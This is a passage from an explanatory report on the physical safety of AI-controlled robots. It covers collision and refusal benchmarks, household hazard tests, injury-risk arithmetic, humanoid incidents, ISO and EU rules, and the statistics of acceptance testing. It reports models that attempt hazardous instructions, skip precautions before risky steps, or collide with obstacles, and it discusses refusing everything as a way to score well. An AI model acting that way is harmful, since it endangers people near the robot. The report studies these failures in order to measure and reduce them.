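| OpenVLA-OFT | 44 | 72 | 49 | 52 |
| π0 | 28 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 58 | 86 | 59 | 55 |
| UniVLA | 23 | 38 | 36 | 22 |
| VLA-JEPA | 40 | 75 | 50 | 48 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38 | 73 | 49 | 51 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45 | 78 | 52 | 52 |

π0.5 averages 64% here and about 97% on standard LIBERO, but collisions explain only part of the difference. At the hardest level of the hand suite, it succeeded safely in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. Even if every collision had spoiled an episode that was about to succeed, its ordinary success rate would have been 61.3%. In most of the failures that Cui and colleagues examined, the arm hit nothing. It hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward position or picked up the wrong object. Most of these would be a nuisance rather than a danger, though picking up the wrong bottle could be serious in a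 kitchen that contains bleach.

Training data had a large effect on collisions. Without any fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations without obstacles reduced this only to 60.3%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rate was similar, at 64.0%. When trained on collision-free demonstrations around obstacles, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes with familiar table-top obstacles and 10.0% with unfamiliar hands. The comparison is rough because the tests may not have used the same tasks, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. An arm trained only on demonstrations without obstacles is therefore likely to hit obstacles when they are present.

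Collisions can also increase while the success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's safe success fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. Over 150 episodes, the usual number for one suite at one level, that would be a rise from four collisions to about nine, so the increase may be partly chance.

### Refusing a dangerous instruction

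For the reasoning suite, Cui and colleagues tested RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP instead of the VLAs. They gave each model a still image and an instruction, and asked whether the action was safe. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Kind of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80 | 56 |
| Sounds harmless but defies physical common sense | 40 | 72 |
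| Dangerous only because of the surroundings | 20 | 36 |

There are only five tasks of each kind, so the exact percentages don't mean much. A more important limitation is that no model was tested on both the physical and the semantic tasks. A VLA outputs only movements, so the closest it can come to refusing is to keep the arm still. The LIBERO-PRO experiments suggest that many VLAs wouldn't do even that, since the arm moved almost as usual when the instruction was random letters.

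A refusal rate on its own also favours a model that refuses everything. Cui and colleagues therefore made a second set that includes harmless instructions, and scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of dangerous instructions refused, FP the number of harmless ones refused, and FN the number of dangerous ones accepted. This helps, but not completely. With 50 instructions of each type, a robot that refused all 100 would still score 0.67 out of 1.

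Earlier results were worse. On SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark, the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

### Hazards that arise during an ordinary task

In a home, danger often comes from a harmless request carried out in the wrong way. IS-Bench tests this with 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. A model that handles images and text directs the robot by choosing from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing an object. The benchmark therefore tests which steps the model chooses, not how gently the robot carries them out.

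Lu and colleagues link each risk to the step that triggers it. Some precautions must come before that step, such as moving a power strip before pouring tea next to it, and others come after, such as turning off the stove. An episode counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task and takes every precaution its actions made necessary, at the right time. The table gives results in percent for three of the 16 models, which had only a general reminder to think about hazards.

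| Model | Task success | Safe success | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |

More than half of GPT-4o's successes were unsafe because, as the last two columns show, the models usually removed a hazard afterwards but seldom prevented one. For example, turning off the stove at the end does little to reduce the fire risk if a bottle of oil stood next to the burner while it was on.

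Telling the models to list the hazards before planning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe success rose to 52.5%. GPT-4o's stayed at 33.8%, while its ordinary success fell to 53.8%. When Lu and colleagues stated exactly which precautions were necessary, GPT-4o's safe success doubled to 67.5%.

They conclude that the main weakness is in noticing hazards. Their results also suggest a problem with acting on them, because GPT-4o named 53% of the hazards when asked in advance but took only 17% of the precautions needed before a risky step. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a similar finding from another benchmark, AgentSafe, where many systems recognised hazards but didn't plan around them.

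All 16 models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do considerably better, but the gap between the rates of success and safe success is a good reason to measure both.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has developed a series of semantic safety tests called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which uses text, images and video to test a model's common-sense knowledge of physical danger, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee.

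Jindal and colleagues found that models performed differently on text than on images or video, and had trouble keeping to the physical limits of a particular robot. Smaller models, and those with less computing time per answer, typically did worse. This is a problem for robots because they may need to respond quickly, for example before a child reaches the cup.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026 and concerns models that direct a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it tests whether such a model refuses unsafe tool calls (the commands that link it to the VLA), can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that the model must monitor the robot's surroundings and enforce safety rules.

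Giving a robot credit for asking is better than scoring only whether it completes the task. If a robot finds an unlabelled bottle next to the cooking oil, the best response is to ask what is in it. Butter-Bench gave no credit for checking when unsure.

Google also uses a Human Proximity benchmark, which comes closer to physical safety because it measures how well a model detects people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is the company's account of its own model, and a successful stop doesn't show how often the robot would fail to stop. The benchmark also doesn't test how the VLA moves the arm, which would still require something like SafeLIBERO.

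### Can a simulator measure safety?

Safety benchmarks depend most on what simulators model worst, and contact is the clearest example. If a collision behaves like a mass hitting a spring, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so a simulated glass that is four times too soft would produce half the real force. A robot arm could then stay below the benchmark's force limit in simulation but break the real glass.

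Simulated collision rates are more reliable than simulated forces, because whether a robot arm touches a glass depends mainly on shapes and positions. Collision rates can still be wrong if the real arm lags behind its commands or the camera misplaces the glass by a few centimetres. Both measurements are more reliable when the simulation includes realistic delays and sensor errors.

Simulated people are a harder problem. In LIBERO-Safety, a hand slides back and forth along a line or circles at a constant speed. A real person might reach for the same bottle as the robot, or pull back and then change their mind. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack this unpredictability, and IS-Bench leaves out people's activities.

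The argument for these benchmarks is that they expose failures without hurting anyone. π0.5 had a collision in about 1,330 of SafeLIBERO's 1,600 episodes. Few laboratories could afford that many collisions on a physical robot, and it would be wrong to run such a test with a person's hand in the way.

This is a strong argument for using the benchmarks to reject policies. If an arm regularly hits a stationary milk carton in simulation, its developers have good reason to fix that before trying it near people. A low collision rate is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because the simulator may leave out conditions that would cause collisions in the real world. Refusal tests depend less on the quality of the simulated physics because they test decisions. Physical robots also fail to refuse harmful tasks. Tom's Hardware reported trials in which AI-controlled robot arms attempted such tasks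 97% of the time.

Both LIBERO-based benchmarks include a small test on a physical robot. Hu and colleagues gave a Franka arm two tasks with obstacles, using a version of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations. In their video, the arm hits the obstacles without AEGIS and avoids them with it. Cui and colleagues had an arm controlled by π0 move a bowl to a plate while a fragile bottle stood in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over when it ran without a filter, but went around it when a filter similar to AEGIS was added.

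These demonstrations agree with the simulated results and show that such filters can work on real hardware. But neither group reports a physical collision rate, so they don't show whether a policy that collides in 10% of simulated episodes would do so in 5% or 40% of physical ones. A proper check would run several policies past the same obstacles in simulation and on a physical robot, where the obstacles could be made of foam, and compare collision rates as researchers already do with success rates. If two policies' physical rates differed as much as π0.5's did in simulation with and without AEGIS, 20 episodes per policy would probably be enough to detect the difference, with about 3 collision-free episodes for one policy and 14 for the other.

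## How can a robot's error injure someone or damage equipment, and what prevents it?

A robot's error injures someone only if a person is within reach, the safeguards fail, and the contact is hard, sharp or hot enough to hurt. Simulation benchmarks mainly help estimate how often the error happens. In factories, fences and automatic stops can protect people even from a bad control policy. These safeguards work less well in homes and on shared floors, and least well around humanoids, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone.

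### From an error to an injury

The expected number of injuries per hour is a product of five factors:

$$r = n \times p_{\text{error}} \times p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{fail}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

Here n is the number of turns per hour and p_error is the chance that a turn contains a dangerous error. The other factors are the chances that someone is within reach when that happens, that the safeguards then fail to prevent contact, and that the contact causes an injury.

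The table shows this for the same policy in two places, using invented numbers. At the factory workstation, a scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. In the home kitchen, the only safeguard is a camera system that often misses people.

| Factor | Workstation | Kitchen | Does a simulated benchmark help estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per hour | 3,600 | 3,600 | No need, since the robot's settings determine it |
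| Dangerous error in a turn | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Roughly, if it records harm |
| Someone within reach | 5% | 30% | No |
| Safeguards fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | No |
| Contact injures | 20% | 20% | A little, if it records forces |
| **Average time between injuries** | **2.8 million hours** | **930 hours** | |

The kitchen has 3,000 times as many injuries per hour as the workstation, although the policy makes the same errors in both. Cutting the policy's dangerous errors by 90% would still leave the kitchen with 300 times the workstation's original injury rate.

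A LIBERO score doesn't even provide p_error, because it doesn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. SafeLIBERO's collision rate comes closer, but it applies to scenes with obstacles deliberately placed near the arm. An engineer would still have to find out how often obstacles are that close to the arm in the real kitchen.

The factors can also affect each other. Bright glare could blind both the policy's camera and the safeguard's. If the safeguard fails one time in 1,000 overall but one time in ten in glare, and half of the dangerous errors happen in glare, then it fails for about one dangerous error in 20. Using the one-in-1,000 figure would make the robot look about 50 times safer than it is.

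A bruise and a fractured skull count equally in the product, so engineers need to calculate it separately for each severity of injury. The product also leaves out injuries from correct movements, such as when an arm swings as intended but hits someone who steps into its path.

### Impacts, trapped hands and dropped objects

The force of an impact depends on speed, stiffness and whether the person's body can move away. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

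$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where v is the robot's speed, m_r is the effective mass of its moving part and m_h is that of the body part it hits.

If an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a hand of 0.6 kilograms, and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 206 newtons at 1 metre per second and 412 newtons at 2 metres per second. Doubling the arm's mass would add less than 2% to the force, because the light hand is pushed aside.

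If the hand is resting on a table, it can't move away, so the calculation uses the arm's full 10 kilograms and the peak force at 1 metre per second rises to about 870 newtons. The motors may keep pressing after the impact. Stopping the arm may not free the hand, because the brakes can hold the arm in place until someone releases them.

Objects in the gripper can also cause injury or damage. A 1-kilogram bottle dropped from 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 metres per second, with about 15 joules of energy. Hot coffee can scald someone without forceful contact, and a knife can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded finger. A policy that picks up the wrong object can therefore make an otherwise safe movement dangerous.

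### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

A fixed robot arm usually becomes safer when it loses power, because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged humanoid stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If an 80-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, the fall releases

$$E = mgh = 80 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 706 \text{ joules}$$

A 10-kilogram weight would have to fall 7.2 metres to release as much energy as the robot's fall. The floor and the robot's own joints absorb part of that energy, so a person underneath wouldn't receive all of it. The same robot has only 10 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 0.5 metres per second. A low speed limit makes walking collisions much milder but does almost nothing to make falls less dangerous.

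The head can also land faster than a dropped object would. If the robot tips over like a uniform rigid pole of height L, its top hits the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

For a height of 1.8 metres, that is 7.3 metres per second, compared with 5.9 for an object dropped from the same height.

These weights are realistic. A Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished in mid-2026, describes humanoids that weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The 4NE1, from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 176 pounds, or about 80 kilograms, the weight used in the example.

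Choosing how to stop a humanoid in an emergency is therefore difficult. If the robot is swinging its arms near a worker, cutting the power stops the motors from driving the arms but makes the robot fall. Leaving the power on keeps it upright but relies on the control system that may have caused the problem.

Neura's founder says that after a fault such as a dead knee joint, the 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should reduce how far the robot falls sideways, but it doesn't remove the energy of the fall. Another company, Dexmate, uses a wheeled base instead of legs. The base holds the battery and electronics, so the robot has a low centre of mass and stays upright without power.

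A robot can also sit down before a fault happens, so that it has less far to fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit 5, which can move away, stop or sit down when it detects a person. But sitting down takes time and working motors, so it helps only if the robot detects the person before the fault happens.

### Damage to robots, tools and goods

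The same method works for equipment if the last factor becomes the chance of damage and the result is multiplied by the cost of that damage. However, two of the factors that protect people often don't protect goods. A glass in the gripper is always within reach, and most safeguards detect people rather than glasses. A force limit that prevents injury to a hand can also be far too high for a paper cup.

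A hypothetical robot arm makes 3,600 turns per hour and drops a glass once in 100,000 turns. If half of the dropped glasses break and each costs €5, the drops cost an average of 9 cents per hour. The arm also drives its gripper into the table once in a million turns. If one in ten of these crashes destroys a €3,000 gripper, the crashes cost an average of €1.08 per hour. The crashes are ten times rarer than the drops but cost twelve times as much per hour, so an engineer who only counted errors would fix the less expensive problem first.

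A robot's error can damage the robot itself, which may be the most expensive equipment in the room. Landymore (2026) reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that a Chinese robot slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Two robots also broke during data collection for ASAP, the learned simulator correction. Such damage can also endanger people, for example if sparks start a fire or a cracked gripper drops its load.

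### Reported incidents and their causes

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a Unitree G1 had kicked a child in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The child was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, which cites Shanghai Daily. The mother complained that staff were slow to react.

*Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026) reports that, according to the parents of a child kicked by a humanoid robot, staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous. RT is the Russian state broadcaster, so the report needs some caution. If the parents' account is right, the kick may have been part of the show, and the main failure was that a child could stand within reach of the robot, which a better control policy would not have fixed.

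NDTV also describes a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before, when a robot tripped and kicked about on the ground while the performers stepped back. It attributes the incident to the number of people nearby but gives no evidence.

Another G1 lost its balance during a performance in China, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, according to Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*. The robot thrashed its limbs when it hit the ground and struck him, injuring his nose. Here too the factors affect each other, because people may come within reach just when a robot starts to fall.

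Eren Chen, who shared the video, blamed reinforcement learning. He wrote that Unitree had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up again. This is plausible because a reward for standing up doesn't discourage hitting a bystander unless it also penalises contact. But Chen was commenting on a video, not reporting an investigation, and he says he works for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker. Futurism notes that G1 robots in other videos often thrash after a fall.

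The same article mentions a G1 that kicked a man in the groin while copying his martial arts moves. The robot may have done exactly what he asked. A humanoid also danced out of control in a California restaurant. Mint includes a restaurant mishap of this kind among recent viral incidents but gives no cause.

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2025. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel claims the company dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 millimetres (a quarter of an inch) deep into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" his safety plan after he presented it to investors.

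Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his allegations in court. No ruling appears to have been reported. Even if the account of the refrigerator is accurate, it concerns the force the robot could exert and doesn't establish whether a learned policy, other software or a motor caused the blow.

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt someone. This is only partly reassuring, because the companies have an interest in the answer and many humanoids have worked behind barriers or only for short demonstrations. Nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many hours the robots spent near people.

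None of these reports establishes that an error by a VLA injured anyone. The nose injury comes closest, but the only evidence that a learned policy was at fault is one man's interpretation of a video. The incidents are better evidence that even a humanoid as small as the G1 can hurt someone when it kicks or falls.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the policy

The main objection to inferring risk from a policy's errors is that a good safeguard works regardless of the policy. If opening the gate in a fence stops the arm, it stops whether it was about to put a bottle in a basket or throw it across the room. In the formula, the fence makes p_reach almost zero, so the injury rate is almost zero even if p_error is large.

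This objection is strong for industrial robots, and it applies to some humanoids too. Mint reports that Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for mines and construction sites, argues that the robot can reduce risk by replacing people who work near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery.

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation, including the tool, the objects the robot handles and the space around it. People can work near a robot without a fence if other safeguards reduce the risk enough.

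*Contact limits* allow the robot to touch someone but restrict how hard. They come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which sets them by body part, based on the onset of pain rather than injury. For a hand, the limit is 140 newtons of sustained force, or 280 newtons for a brief impact. The arm in the earlier example would stay within the impact limit at 1 metre per second if the hand could move away, but would exceed it at 2 metres per second. If the arm could trap the hand against a table, it would have to slow to about 0.3 metres per second, and then stop pressing before the sustained limit applied.

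There are also limits on pressure, because a narrow edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force. Meeting these limits doesn't make it acceptable for a robot to move a knife near someone, so engineers have to consider whatever the robot may be holding.

*Speed and separation monitoring* aims to prevent contact altogether. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before it could reach them. A simplified formula for the minimum distance is

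$$S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b + C$$

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the system's reaction time, and t_b and d_b are the robot's braking time and distance. C is a margin for measurement errors and for a hand reaching past the sensor.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the safety margin is 0.2 metres. If the arm is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds, it must start reacting by the time the person is 1.34 metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking strength, it can wait until the person is 0.55 metres away. An arm can therefore work quickly when nobody is near and slow down as someone approaches.

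Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which uses this kind of monitoring, had received certification to work at high speed without a fence. The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed it would travel a metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which is more than its reach of 0.9 metres, so it has to slow down well before anyone can touch it. The company's own announcement includes no accident data, but it shows that a certifier accepted sensors in place of a fence.

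The safeguards also have to be reliable. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from Performance Level a to e, and industrial robots are commonly required to meet level d. At that level, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or less than one in 500 years for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. Mantis says all 47 of the MR-1's safety functions meet this level.

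This reliability figure mainly covers faults in the safety system, such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay. A scanner that meets the figure can still miss a crouching person if someone mounted it too high. Safeguards that use learned vision models can also fail while their hardware works. Perception errors caused most of the AEGIS filter's failures.

Safeguards also need protection against tampering, because someone who gained access to the controller might be able to raise a speed limit without changing the policy. ISO 10218-1:2025 includes cybersecurity requirements, and the testing company SGS says its checks on a series of Dobot arms included access control, secure updates and protection of the robot's configuration.

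### Homes, shared floors and balancing robots

The objection is weaker in a home, where people won't fence off the robot. The safeguards have to be built into the robot itself, and its users include untrained children and visitors. The contact limits in ISO 10218 are meant for workers, so a force tolerable for an adult at a workstation may be too high for a child.

The robot's tasks are also much less predictable. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* points out that most research on robot safety covers narrow tasks where safety is easy to define, such as factory work in which the robot must not hit anyone who enters its workspace. A home robot could obey every limit on speed and force and still put a bottle of oil next to a lit burner. Only the policy, or a separate system that understands the scene, could prevent that.

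The institute expects developers to fix frequent failures, such as freezing, breaking objects or hitting people, because nobody would buy a robot that did these things often. It worries more about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm. Commercial pressure seems likely to remove errors that customers notice every week, but less likely to remove one that happens once in several years, since most customers will never see it.

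On a shared factory floor, the danger zone moves with the robot. Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and needs one second to come to a balanced stop. With the same reaction time, walking person and margin as before, the minimum distance is about 2.6 metres. In a busy aisle, people would often come closer than that, so the robot would stop constantly. Its owner would then have a reason to loosen the limits or switch the safeguard off. A policy that works badly around people can therefore weaken a safeguard that was supposed to be independent of it.

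Giving the safety system more information can reduce unnecessary stops. Fort Robotics, for example, combines data from the robot with data from sensors around the workspace, so that the robot can respond to a person's position and pose. Nvidia sells a safety system that stops the robot when conditions look dangerous and otherwise lets it keep working. An Nvidia director told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Closer communication should make the stops more sensible, but it also creates more ways for one fault to affect both systems.

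Reducing the robot's speed and strength is a simpler safeguard. Brad Porter, the head of Cobot, says his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Lower speed and strength limit the harm from any error, including an unforeseen one, but they also limit what the robot can do.

The objection is weakest for balancing robots. If a learned policy keeps a humanoid upright, it also keeps the robot from falling on someone, so the policy is no longer separate from the safeguard. Stopping the policy could cause such a fall. Keeping people at a distance still works if they stay farther away than the robot's full length when it falls.

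The required reliability is then very high. A humanoid that fell only once in 10,000 hours would still fall 100 times as often as Performance Level d allows for dangerous failures. The comparison is loose, since many falls would happen with nobody nearby. Even so, success in 20-second HumanoidBench episodes doesn't come close to demonstrating this kind of reliability.

### A standard for robots that can fall

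An ISO group is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need power to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The group chose this definition because companies couldn't agree on what counts as a humanoid, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by early 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, said the standard should appear around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. Until then, makers have to work with standards written mainly for other machines, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 13482 for service robots and ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks.

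ISO 25785-1 will be voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. It also covers only industrial robots, so it won't set rules for humanoids in homes. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

China has moved faster with more general standards. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the 80-kilogram robot in the earlier example would have at most 10 joules of kinetic energy when it walked into someone, but it would still release 706 joules in a fall.

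The Chinese standards also set minimum success rates, including 90% for grasping rigid objects with one arm and 85% for objects that bend or break easily. These are useful measures of ability, but a robot could meet the second and still fail with 15 of every 100 fragile objects. The standards include a common simulation platform so that different companies' results can be compared, but that comparison will have the same limits as any other simulated score.

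### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is binding law. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Webinar* by the Swedish research institute RISE. One of its aims, according to the safety agency EU-OSHA, is to improve on the old directive's coverage of autonomous mobile machines and AI that performs safety functions.

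The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. This resembles the engineering distinction between a safeguard and a policy. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One covers safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. A learned system that detects people and stops the arm could fall into this category. A policy that only moves bottles apparently would not, even if it often dropped them.

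The distinction is harder to apply to a balancing humanoid, because its walking policy both moves the robot and keeps it from falling. Whether the policy counts as a safety component could depend on how the manufacturer divides up the system.

When the European Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter assessment, it must combine the probability of harm with its severity. It also considers how often and how long people are exposed, whether they can avoid the harm and whether it is reversible. A benchmark score doesn't include most of this information. The Commission must also consider past accidents and serious "close calls", so a robot's near misses could affect how the law treats similar machines.

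A later change to a robot's hardware or software can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard that requires additional guards. Installing a new policy might therefore raise legal questions if it made the arm enter a part of the workspace it had never used before.

The regulation doesn't cover machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes some household appliances covered by other EU rules, so the maker of a home robot must first determine which law applies. Companies may show a noncompliant robot at a trade fair or demonstration if a sign makes this clear and they take adequate measures to protect people. In the EU, letting a child stand within reach of a kicking robot would probably breach that duty.

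The EU has also removed machinery from the direct reach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The French organisation EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act for the same machine.

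Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap. The AI Act has detailed requirements for data, cybersecurity and quality management, while the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the machinery rules. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why.

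When the Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027, manufacturers will have to meet its general safety requirements, and some learned safety functions will need an outside assessment. But the detailed AI requirements may arrive more than a year and a half later, and the ISO standard for balancing robots isn't due until mid-2028. Companies that put humanoids on floors shared with people before then will have to work out for themselves how to stop one safely without making it fall.

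## What would an acceptance test on the physical robot have to show?

An acceptance test would have to show that harmful errors are rare enough in the conditions where the robot will work, and that the robot's safeguards stop most of the errors that remain. A few dozen successful trials are far too few. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and statistical methods reduce that number only moderately. It therefore makes sense to collect the evidence in stages, letting people come closer to the robot only as its record improves.

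### How little fifty trials prove

Suppose a robot arm puts a bottle in a basket in 47 of 50 physical trials. The measured success rate is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 83% to 99%. If the arm handles a thousand bottles a day, it might fail with anywhere from about 10 to about 170 of them.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt. If the arm fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

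$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. To show that the arm drops fewer than one bottle in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a drop. If the test plan allows one drop, the engineer needs about 47,000 trials.

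An arm also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. An arm that drops one bottle in 100,000 on average, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of dropping at least one in 30,000 trials. Rejecting a bad arm takes far fewer trials, because one that drops a bottle in every hundred will almost certainly drop one within the first few hundred trials.

### Results hold only for conditions like those tested

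The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Suppose the arm handles 30,000 dry bottles without a drop, which by the rule would put its drop rate below about one in 10,000. If one bottle in 50 at its workplace is wet, and the arm drops one in 20 of those, its real rate is about one drop in 1,000 bottles, ten times that limit.

Choosing test bottles at random from the real work would help, but a condition that affects 1% of bottles has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 trials. It is better to test known difficulties on purpose and weight each result by how often the condition occurs. Many repeats from a few starting positions are a poor substitute, because ten trials from each of five positions give a fair idea of how the arm performs from those positions but not from others.

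The test should also run at working speed, because a slower arm is less likely to let a bottle slip. The result, including its confidence interval, applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Training involves chance, so a second policy trained on the same data can behave differently.

### Stopping early when comparing two policies

Developers often have to choose between two policies before they test either at length. With an ordinary statistical test, they must fix the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. If they keep adding trials whenever the result is unclear, each new analysis is another chance for one policy to look better by luck, and the risk of a false result rises above the intended 5%.

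*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called STEP that lets the tester check after every trial whether one policy is better. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring one policy better. A computer then works out in advance whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. STEP spreads the permitted risk evenly over the test, so with a risk of 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk it may use.

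The table shows the results on physical robots. The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials.

| Comparison | Success rates (%) | Trials of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, two versions of a policy | 56 and 92 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28 and 80 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two levels of clutter | 59 and 68 | No decision after 100 |
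| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68 and 76 | No decision after 100 |

Snyder and colleagues had run 50 trials of each policy on the towel task, and STEP would have made more than half of them unnecessary. It saved no trials on the carrot tasks, where the policies differed by 8 or 9 percentage points. But it didn't identify either policy as better on weak evidence, and the tester could have continued if the maximum number of trials had been higher.

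Sequential testing is therefore most useful for ruling out clearly worse policies. Differences that matter for safety are often much smaller than 8 points, such as the difference between one drop in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Even the better of two policies may be unacceptable.

### Correcting simulated trials with physical ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SureSim, which uses a small number of physical trials to correct a large number of simulated ones.

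The tester draws a large set of scenes at random from the conditions of interest and runs the policy in a simulated copy of each. For n of these scenes, also chosen at random, the physical robot attempts the task too. With N further scenes that only the simulator runs, the estimate of the physical success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

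where f is the simulated score in a scene and y is the physical one. The first term is the average simulated score, and the second is the average difference between the paired scores.

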